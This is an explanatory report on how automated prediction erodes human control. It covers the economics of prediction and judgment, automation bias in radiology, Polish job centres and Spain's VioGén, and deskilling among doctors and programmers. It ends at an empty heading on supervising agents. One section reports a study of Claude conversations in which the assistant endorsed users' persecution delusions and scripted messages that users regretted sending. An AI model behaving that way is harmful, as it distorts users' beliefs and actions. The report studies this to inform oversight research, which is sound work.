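# Human agency and control when prediction and decisions are automated

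## Prediction, judgment and control: the basic ideas

Many decisions that people used to make from start to finish now begin with an estimate from a machine. Banks use software to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, hospitals to estimate whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and employers to rank candidates. A person may read the estimate and decide, or the software may also choose the response and carry it out while a person supervises, sometimes only in name. Researchers who study human agency and control under automation examine how much influence people keep over the results as this shift continues. They draw on economics, law, political theory, research on how people work with machines and, in recent years, AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm.

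A machine can be right nearly every time and still leave the person in charge unable to change the outcome. Yet people also hand over tasks every day, to plumbers, accountants and thermostats, and lose nothing they care about. To tell these cases apart, it helps to separate estimating what is true from deciding what matters.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) make this separation central to their account of AI. They argue that the recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, which machines now supply cheaply. Prediction here means using known information to estimate something unknown, whether or not it lies in the future. Software that matches a name to a face is predicting in this sense, and so is software that flags a card payment as fraudulent.

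Judgment is deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and so which predicted risks are worth taking. Agrawal and colleagues use the card payment to show why decisions need judgment. If a bank knew for certain whether a payment was honest, it would know whether to approve it. In practice the bank is unsure, so it must also decide how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief. Records of past fraud help the bank estimate the odds, but not decide how much weight to give a customer's embarrassment at the till.

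A loan makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a bank earns 100 if the borrower repays and loses 900 if the borrower defaults, and that it counts a refusal as zero. Write p for the chance of default. The average result of lending is then

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p

which is above zero only when p is below 0.10. So the bank should lend when the chance of default is below 10%. An applicant with a 4% chance of default is worth 60 to the bank on average, and an applicant with a 12% chance would cost it 20.

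The model supplies p. People supply the judgment when they set the 100 and the 900 and when they assume, as is easy to overlook, that a refusal costs nothing. If the bank decides that turning away a borrower who would have repaid costs it 50 in lost goodwill, the cut-off moves to about 14%, and the applicant with the 12% chance gets the loan even though the prediction hasn't changed.

Choice means picking an option (here, to lend or refuse) based on both the prediction and the judgment. Action means carrying out that choice by sending the money or a refusal letter.

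A prediction can be worthless without judgment about what each action would pay. In a small model by Agrawal and colleagues, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays either R (more than S) or r (less than S) depending on the state of the world. She has not yet worked out in which states the risky action pays R, and knows only that it does so in any given state with probability v. Its average payoff is therefore vR + (1 − v)r in every state, which the model assumes is no higher than S. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't change this average, so she takes the safe action with or without the forecast. If she could also work out the payoffs at no cost, the forecast would become useful, because she could take the risky action when it pays R and the safe one otherwise, raising her average payoff to vR + (1 − v)S.

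### How software takes over the judgment

Suppose the bank's programmers now add one line to the software: approve if p is below 0.10. Somebody set that threshold once, perhaps years ago, by weighing a gain of 100 against a loss of 900. The software applies it to every applicant, and nobody repeats the weighing when an application arrives. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation this way, as encoding judgment in a machine's behaviour. They give the example of self-driving cars, where it is fairly easy to say in advance what the car should do in each situation, so a machine that can recognise the situation can also drive.

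The line of code stays in force after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose that house prices fall, so the bank recovers less from borrowers who default, and each default now costs it 1,900. The right cut-off drops to 5%, but the software still approves an applicant with an 8% chance of default, on whom the bank will lose 60 on average. Although the prediction is accurate, the judgment is out of date, and the bank will keep losing money on such loans until a person notices and edits the number.

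Agrawal and colleagues speculate about how much of their judgment people will eventually write down for machines to apply. They suggest that people will automate common situations, because somebody already knows the best response to them. People would also automate situations that are too rare or unclear for a useful forecast, since a machine can apply a fixed default as well as a person can. Human judgment would remain in between, where a machine can recognise the situation but nobody has decided the response in advance. Even these decisions may later be automated, because others can study how people make them and program a machine to do the same.

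Their later work suggests the opposite. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) splits judgment into two skills. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given state, as when a physician moves from a diagnosis to a treatment. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be improved. The bank's 10% rule captures only payoff judgment. Noticing that people just above the cut-off might be good customers for a smaller loan takes opportunity judgment. In the 2025 model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, and usually that of payoff judgment too. Since full automation requires people to specify their judgment beforehand, better tools could make it less attractive.

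Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show in a model that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. This can be reasonable, because judgment takes time and effort.

The 2019 model assumes, but does not prove, that only humans can supply judgment. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb grants that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment as well, which leaves people to "move up the stack" to more general decisions. He sees limits to this, because the data may never suffice, tastes change, and people leave much of what they want unsaid. Still, in the loan office, a model trained on twenty years of loan officers' approvals and refusals may reproduce the cut-off they used in practice, although nobody ever wrote down 10%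 or 900.

A company can also hand over judgment when it chooses an AI vendor. Goldfarb says in the same interview that the company delegates its understanding of what matters to that vendor. For example, a small bank that buys a scoring product with a recommended cut-off has adopted somebody else's values for the 100 and 900, quite possibly without asking what they were.

### Four functions that machines can take over

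The economists' terms describe what goes into a decision. A scheme from research on aviation and other human–machine systems helps identify which parts of the work a machine is doing. The textbook chapter *Automation* defines automation as technology that performs all or part of a task for a user. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide these tasks into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

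In the loan office, gathering information means collecting payslips and credit records. Analysing it means using them to estimate the chance of default, which is the prediction. Selecting a decision means comparing that chance with the cut-off, and carrying it out means sending the money or the refusal. One bank might automate the gathering and analysis and leave the rest to its staff. Another might automate everything but let an officer stop a payment within the hour. Both could say that they use AI in lending and that a human is involved, but staff at the first bank decide on each loan, while the officer at the second can only stop a payment.

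In this scheme, judgment is part of selecting a decision rather than a separate function, because selecting requires a standard. So a bank that automates the selection also automates some judgment, whether or not anyone there realizes it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A loan officer who used to interview applicants and now reads scores still has her job and title, and perhaps still signs the decisions, but she may no longer have any influence over them.

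### Agency, control and delegation

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and to act on them in ways that affect what happens. Control requires more, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and revise them. A resident who joins a campaign to save the local library has agency, because she acts on her own aim and may well change the outcome, but she lacks control because she cannot reliably secure that outcome. A lottery winner did not control the win, because it came from luck. No one controls the sunrise, even though it is dependable, because it would happen without them.

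Delegation is giving a person or machine the task of deciding or acting on one's behalf. When a woman takes a taxi to the station, the driver chooses the lanes, turnings and speed, and probably knows the city better than she does. She has delegated nearly every decision on the journey, but she still controls it because she chose the destination and can change it halfway, and the car will go where she says. Chin and colleagues distinguish whoever sets a goal from the system used to reach it, and in their terms the driver and the car are her system.

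In a variation on this example, the driver asks at every junction whether she is happy with the route, but the car follows a fixed course whatever she answers. She has far more chances to give her approval than before but no control, even if she happens to end up at the station. Results and the number of times somebody clicks "approve" are therefore poor measures of control, because neither shows what would have happened if the person had wanted something else.

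Delegation is revocable if the person can take the task back in practice, and a formal right to do so may not be enough. For example, a bank is free to switch off its lending software, but if it no longer employs anyone who can assess a borrower, it would then have to stop lending.

Control also comes at different levels and belongs to particular people, as Chin and colleagues stress. A passenger can lose control of the route and keep control of the destination. In the bank, the directors who set the cut-off may be firmly in control of lending while the officer who confirms each result on a screen controls nothing. "Have humans lost control?" has no clear answer until one says which humans, and of what. (A fuller theory also asks whether anyone understands the system and can answer for what it does.)

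### From scores to agents

The loan example describes an older kind of system, which produces one number for a person or a rule to use. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb says that when he and his co-authors published their book *Prediction Machines* in 2018, he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. That text can include computer commands, so once engineers connect the model to other software, its predictions can trigger actions.

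*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this affects the person who has to supervise. With a conventional system, the supervisor checked a single output, such as a risk score. Chatbots and similar tools produce long passages of text or code, for which there is often no single correct answer to check against. AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal without a person programming or directing each one. They take these steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and some steps may delete files or move money. This is a position paper that gathers other researchers' findings to support a case, but the sequence it describes is hard to dispute.

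An agent can perform all four functions repeatedly. Suppose the bank tells an agent to clear its backlog of loan applications. The agent might write to applicants for missing payslips, run the scoring model, query an odd result, draft terms and send the offers. Each step involves small choices, such as how long to wait for a reply before refusing, and each choice depends on some view of what matters. Nobody explicitly set values like the 100 and the 900 for these choices. The bank only told the agent to clear the backlog, so the agent's training and design determined how it weighed them.

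Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as setting its own goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, and they leave aside whether it is conscious. If they are right, the taxi passenger may one day have a driver with its own destinations in mind. But the loan officer could lose her influence even to a system with no goals of its own, such as one that compares a score with a cut-off and asks her to confirm the result.

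The rest of this report is about two questions. When does a person who is formally in charge stop affecting what happens? And if this occurs in many separate decisions, in banks, laboratories and ministries, does it add up to a loss of influence across society?

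## How a prediction comes to make the decision

A loan officer can lose her influence over lending without anyone overruling her. This happens if she has a good reason to follow the software's prediction each time it differs from her own judgment.

### The good reason to defer

The case for letting a formula decide goes back at least to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would get good grades. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such comparisons, and the experts clearly did better in only eight. Part of the explanation is that people, unlike formulas, don't always give the same facts the same weight.

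Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but his neighbour knows that he broke his leg this morning. The neighbour should ignore the formula. Most reasons for doubting a prediction are weaker than this one, though, and in those cases people will be right more often if they follow the formula.

Suppose the bank's model and the loan officer each predict, yes or no, whether an applicant will repay. The model is right 90% of the time and the officer 80%. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The table shows results for 1,000 applicants, first with this model and then with one that is right 99% of the time.

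| Out of 1,000 applicants | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 792 |
| Only the model right | 180 | 198 |
| Only the officer right | 80 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 206 |
| Model right when they disagree | 69% | 96% |

For a model with accuracy m and a person with accuracy h, the share in the last row is

m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

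which is above one half whenever m is greater than h. So an officer who has only the two answers to go on should side with the model every time, and her accuracy will rise from 80% to 90% if she does. But the bank's decisions now match the model's answers in all 1,000 cases. If she had formed the opposite opinion of every applicant, the same people would have got loans. It was sensible to defer each time, and the result is that the model decides.

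She can do better than the model only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. With the weaker model, there are 80 cases where she is right and the model is wrong, and overriding it in exactly those cases would raise accuracy to 98%. With the stronger model, there are eight such cases among 206 disagreements, so finding them all would add less than one percentage point.

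Real errors are rarely independent. If engineers trained the model on the past decisions of officers like her, she and the model probably make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, she misjudges every applicant the 90% model gets wrong. They then disagree about only 100 applicants, and the model is right about all of them, so her agreement provides no check. If they never get the same applicant wrong, they disagree about 300 and the model is right about 200, so deferring to it is still more accurate.

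The stronger objection is that 90% is an average. The model might be right about only 60% of self-employed applicants, say, while the officer is right about 80% of them as usual. In that group the model would be right in just 27% of their disagreements (if the errors are independent), and she should trust her own judgment. She can know this only if somebody keeps separate records for the group and she still forms her own opinion before looking at the screen. An officer who has deferred for a year has little reason to form her own opinion first, and may be losing the skill. Once she stops, there are no disagreements left that could show where the model is less accurate.

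The arithmetic also counts all mistakes equally. For the bank, a default costs far more than a lost customer, so the answer more likely to be right isn't always the better one to act on. An officer who considers only which answer is more likely to be right has already accepted someone else's view of which mistakes matter.

### Pressures that have nothing to do with accuracy

So far the officer has deferred for good reasons, but people can also defer out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias that are familiar from aviation and monitoring work. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice.

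Researchers measure the second form by giving people wrong advice and watching what they do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 40 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

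If the scans were equally hard, a reader who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same whether the suggestions were right or wrong, while a reader who always copied them would have scored 100% when they were right and 0% when they were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' scores were much closer to the second pattern, even though they could see the scans themselves. Experience helped, but not enough to make the experts reliable. The experiment can't show how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions in a clinic, where a useful system would be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

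Some of people's tendency to follow predictions may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy under either label. A likely cause is anchoring, in which a first answer influences the next one. A colleague's second opinion can do the same harm, but an AI system can give one on every scan, which a colleague usually doesn't.

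The order of events may therefore matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared medical experts' initial estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with the estimates they gave after seeing an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of the study's 25% threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, and those 38 give an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. That rate looks low compared with the mammogram results, but it is calculated over all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Still, committing to an estimate first may have protected the experts somewhat.

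In the same experiment, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as unhurried ones (roughly 7%), but their errors seemed to be larger. This is weak evidence at best, because filtering left the researchers with too little data for their planned statistical tests, and they used descriptive figures instead.

Another explanation for over-reliance on automation is how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey gave this explanation, using work from aviation, medicine and the military. A pilot or nurse with five things to watch will give less attention to whatever seems to be running well on its own. Conscientious people will do this too, so telling reviewers to be more careful may not achieve much.

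Software can also make agreement the default, so that one click accepts the machine's answer while disagreement takes work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that carried an AI label. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A designer can therefore reduce overrides by adding a form to fill in, without making the machine more accurate.

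Laboratory results probably overstate automation bias in at least some workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people on Amazon's piecework site for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Being paid by the task also gives people a reason to hurry. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts reading scans and still showed the bias.

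Blame is missing from most of these experiments, and it can lead a careful professional to accept a machine's recommendation without trusting it. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that the machine is wrong. On accuracy alone, she should override it. But suppose her manager would blame her twice as much for a bad override as for accepting a bad recommendation. Her expected blame is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting, so she protects herself by accepting. She will override only when she is more than two-thirds sure that the machine is wrong. If a bad override would bring nine times as much blame, she needs to be more than 90% sure.

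### What override rates can show

Software that Polish job centres used from 2014 combined several of these pressures. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. It scored 24 items, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview, and the counsellor could then accept or change the resulting profile.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labour ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, so these counsellors knew they could change a profile but very seldom did.

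Counsellors had reasons to leave a profile unchanged. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification, and a green warning reminded her that the system recorded every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* likewise reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

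But the counsellors could also influence the result in a way that the override rate didn't measure. They asked open questions and then chose the closest answer from a menu that the applicant couldn't see. The menu listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" when the only problem was the lack of an address. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. About a third of the unemployed were in that profile, and most of them got almost no help.

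*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but worked around it instead of openly correcting it. So the 0.58% figure understates how much the staff affected results. This is not very reassuring, because nobody can check or appeal against influence that leaves no trace. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after a constitutional ruling against it.

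VioGén, a system run by Spain's interior ministry, scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The score guides how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), conducted without access to the code, reports that police leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also notes, so it does not measure police practice in 2022. Spanish officials still gave a figure of about 95% ten years after the study, according to The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

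Eticas at one point misreads this rate per case as the share of police officers, claiming that 95% of them chose not to alter the score, and infers that they delegate their agency to the system. As the Polish numbers show, we can learn little from a rate per case about how many officers ever object. The auditors are more convincing when they complain that nobody can tell whether the officer or the system is responsible for the level of protection.

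Whether 95% is too high depends on how much protection police should provide, and a count of overrides can't settle that. The New York Times found, as reported by The Star, that 55 of 98 women whose killings came under judicial review had been scored as negligible or low risk. These are terrible failures, but the review looked only at women who died. Among all women with a negligible score, about 8% reported further harm, and among those with a low score, about 14% did. If an officer raised every negligible score, about 92 in 100 of the raised scores would belong to women who reported no further harm. Police might reasonably decide that protecting the other eight justifies this.

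In the loan table, an officer who caught every mistake she could, and never overrode a correct answer, would override the 90% model in 8% of cases and the 99% model in 0.8%. An override rate near the Polish one could therefore mean that excellent reviewers are checking a system that is rarely wrong, or that exhausted reviewers are missing the mistakes of a poor one. A high rate isn't proof of good review either, since someone who overrides at random will also produce one. To tell good review from bad, an institution needs to know which overrides were right. It could also plant some wrong recommendations, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many its reviewers catch.

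In Poland it is hard even to say what a correct profile would have been, because a profile was partly a forecast of who would find work and partly a decision about who should get scarce help. Meehl's evidence supports deferring to a formula for the forecast, but not for the decision.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machine advice they should follow, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how people from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and members of the general public responded to advice from an AI. It counts following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of one sample and 3.9% of the other, and algorithm aversion was significantly more common in both.

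This is evidence against the view that people accept machine advice uncritically, but it has limits. The experiment could not detect people who miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. The two counts are also hard to compare. People can wrongly reject advice only when it is right, so the result depends partly on how often the researchers made it right. Other work suggests that people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites Madhavan and Wiegmann, who reported that machine experts lost more credibility than human experts with the same error rates.

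Both errors can happen because people can't tell when the machine is right. If the loan officer settled each disagreement with the 90% model by tossing a coin, she would be right about 850 of the 1,000 applicants, which is more than the 800 she gets right alone but fewer than the model's 900.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content such as text. The combinations also did well where people alone were better than the AI, presumably because those people were better at judging when to ignore it.

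That meta-analysis is now dated, because it covered experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and the systems have changed greatly since. But the weakness it found has not clearly gone away. In the 2026 experiment on tissue samples, experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the AI made their judgments worse more often than better, although that balance also depends on how often the AI was wrong. In the West Point comparison, people rejected right advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice. Neither experiment tests whether human–AI teams in general have improved. But we shouldn't expect better systems alone to fix the problem, because a more accurate model leaves its user with fewer mistakes to find.

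Aversion does preserve a person's influence, but it makes decisions less accurate. An officer who always follows her own opinion changes the result for 260 applicants and is wrong about 100 more of them than the model would have been. Her manager will see those 100 extra mistakes in the accounts and may well respond by taking the decision away from her, so resisting a good model can speed up full automation.

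### Deference in private conversations

Unlike the counsellors and police officers, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner has no supervisor, forms or time quotas, and can ignore the answer without penalty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in this setting, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

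The researchers' central idea is situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might care about the forest but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't reflect her position.

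Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In the severe cases, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, with words like "CONFIRMED". Value judgment distortion potential arises when users leave moral judgments to Claude, for instance by asking repeatedly whether they were wrong, or accepting that a partner is "toxic" because Claude called him that. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over actions that depend on their values. Some users asked at every turn what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send Claude's replies word for word.

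A smaller Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" as agreement with "moderate". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates also varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about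 software development, which made up around 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". They detected no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample, but a person whose values have shifted may not notice, and most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. The researchers therefore treat these figures as probable lower bounds.

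Users were mostly willing participants who asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. It stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

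AI companies train their assistants partly on what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested one such training signal, a model that scores replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The scores therefore did not favor disempowering replies as strongly as people's approval alone might suggest, but they did not discourage them either.

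In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unknown. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase built up over months. People brought more personal subjects to Claude, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in it. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so troubled conversations make up a larger share of those rated. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, and people who leave ratings aren't representative of all users.

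Sharma and colleagues treat deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often rightly. This standard is different from whether a person influences the outcome. A loan officer who defers to a better model, knows how good it is and shares the bank's aims is not situationally disempowered, even though her opinion no longer affects who gets a loan. Someone who sends an apology that she didn't write and doesn't mean may well be situationally disempowered, although she could have deleted it.

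## How people lose the ability to check the machine

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators watch a process that nearly always runs well and have to take over when it goes wrong. By then they have had little practice running it by hand and may not know what state it is in. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that the problem gets worse as the system improves, because operators have fewer reasons to step in.

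Suppose a loan officer used to decide 1,000 applications a year, 50 of them difficult. The bank now lets its software decide the 950 easy ones and sends her the other 50. She will need 20 years to see as many applications as she once saw in one. She no longer sees the ordinary payslips that taught her what honest ones look like, so a forged one stands out less. Her error rate will also rise even if she loses no skill, because only hard cases are left. A manager who compares it with the software's may conclude that she is the weak point.

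Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated process have usually learned to run it by hand, while their successors haven't. So the bank may see no problem for years, until the officers who once did the whole job retire.

### Doctors who work without the software again

Some of the most direct evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors still do some colonoscopies without it, so researchers can check how well they find adenomas on their own.

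*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

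Something other than AI might still explain the result, because the researchers only compared two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a changing mix of patients as possible causes. The mix of patients matters a lot because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in those aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The link with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

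Even if AI did cause the drop, we can't tell from the figures whether the doctors had lost skill or were just looking less carefully. A change in habits is perhaps more likely, since three months seems a short time for an expert to lose an ability built up over years, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

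| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Six doctors' rates fell, five rose and two stayed about the same. This is decent evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage may improve in that time anyway, which could mask a loss. Three of these doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

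The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked unaided during a period when they were also using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. A temporary loss would still be a concern for oversight, because people have to check the software while it is in use.

A third study is more favourable. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura's team followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In the procedures without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary practice could also account for the improvement.

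### Beginners who never learn

The colonoscopy doctors were already skilled, but the worry for beginners is that they will never become skilled. A randomised experiment has examined this.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

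The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the lower scores are hard to attribute to anything other than the AI.

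The gap was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails), probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This is a problem for oversight because checking AI-written code requires that skill.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest but averaged only 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

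The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which can do the work without the user having to think of a question, but they didn't test this.

We also don't know how common such losses are outside experiments. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies can see what people do with their products but not what those people could do alone. Fan argues that we can't tell from existing measurements whether AI has eroded learning across the population.

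### Which lost skills matter

People have lost many skills to machines without harm. Few accountants can add a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors could, but they don't need to, because a second program can check the sum.

Losing a skill matters for oversight if someone needs it to notice and correct the machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested whether people could read code, debug it and understand the ideas behind it. They left out questions on writing code because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. The loan officer can safely forget how to work out interest by hand, but she still needs to know what a healthy small business looks like if the bank relies on her to catch the model's mistakes about self-employed applicants.

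Not everyone has to keep the skill. A bank with 200 loan officers might manage with ten who can still assess a borrower unaided, as long as those ten see enough cases and someone consults them. But it's hard to know in advance which work can be automated without losing the skill. Collecting documents may be how an officer learns to spot a forgery, even though it looks like drudgery. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes the same point about junior scientists, who learn from failed runs and messy data which results should surprise them.

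### Supervising agents

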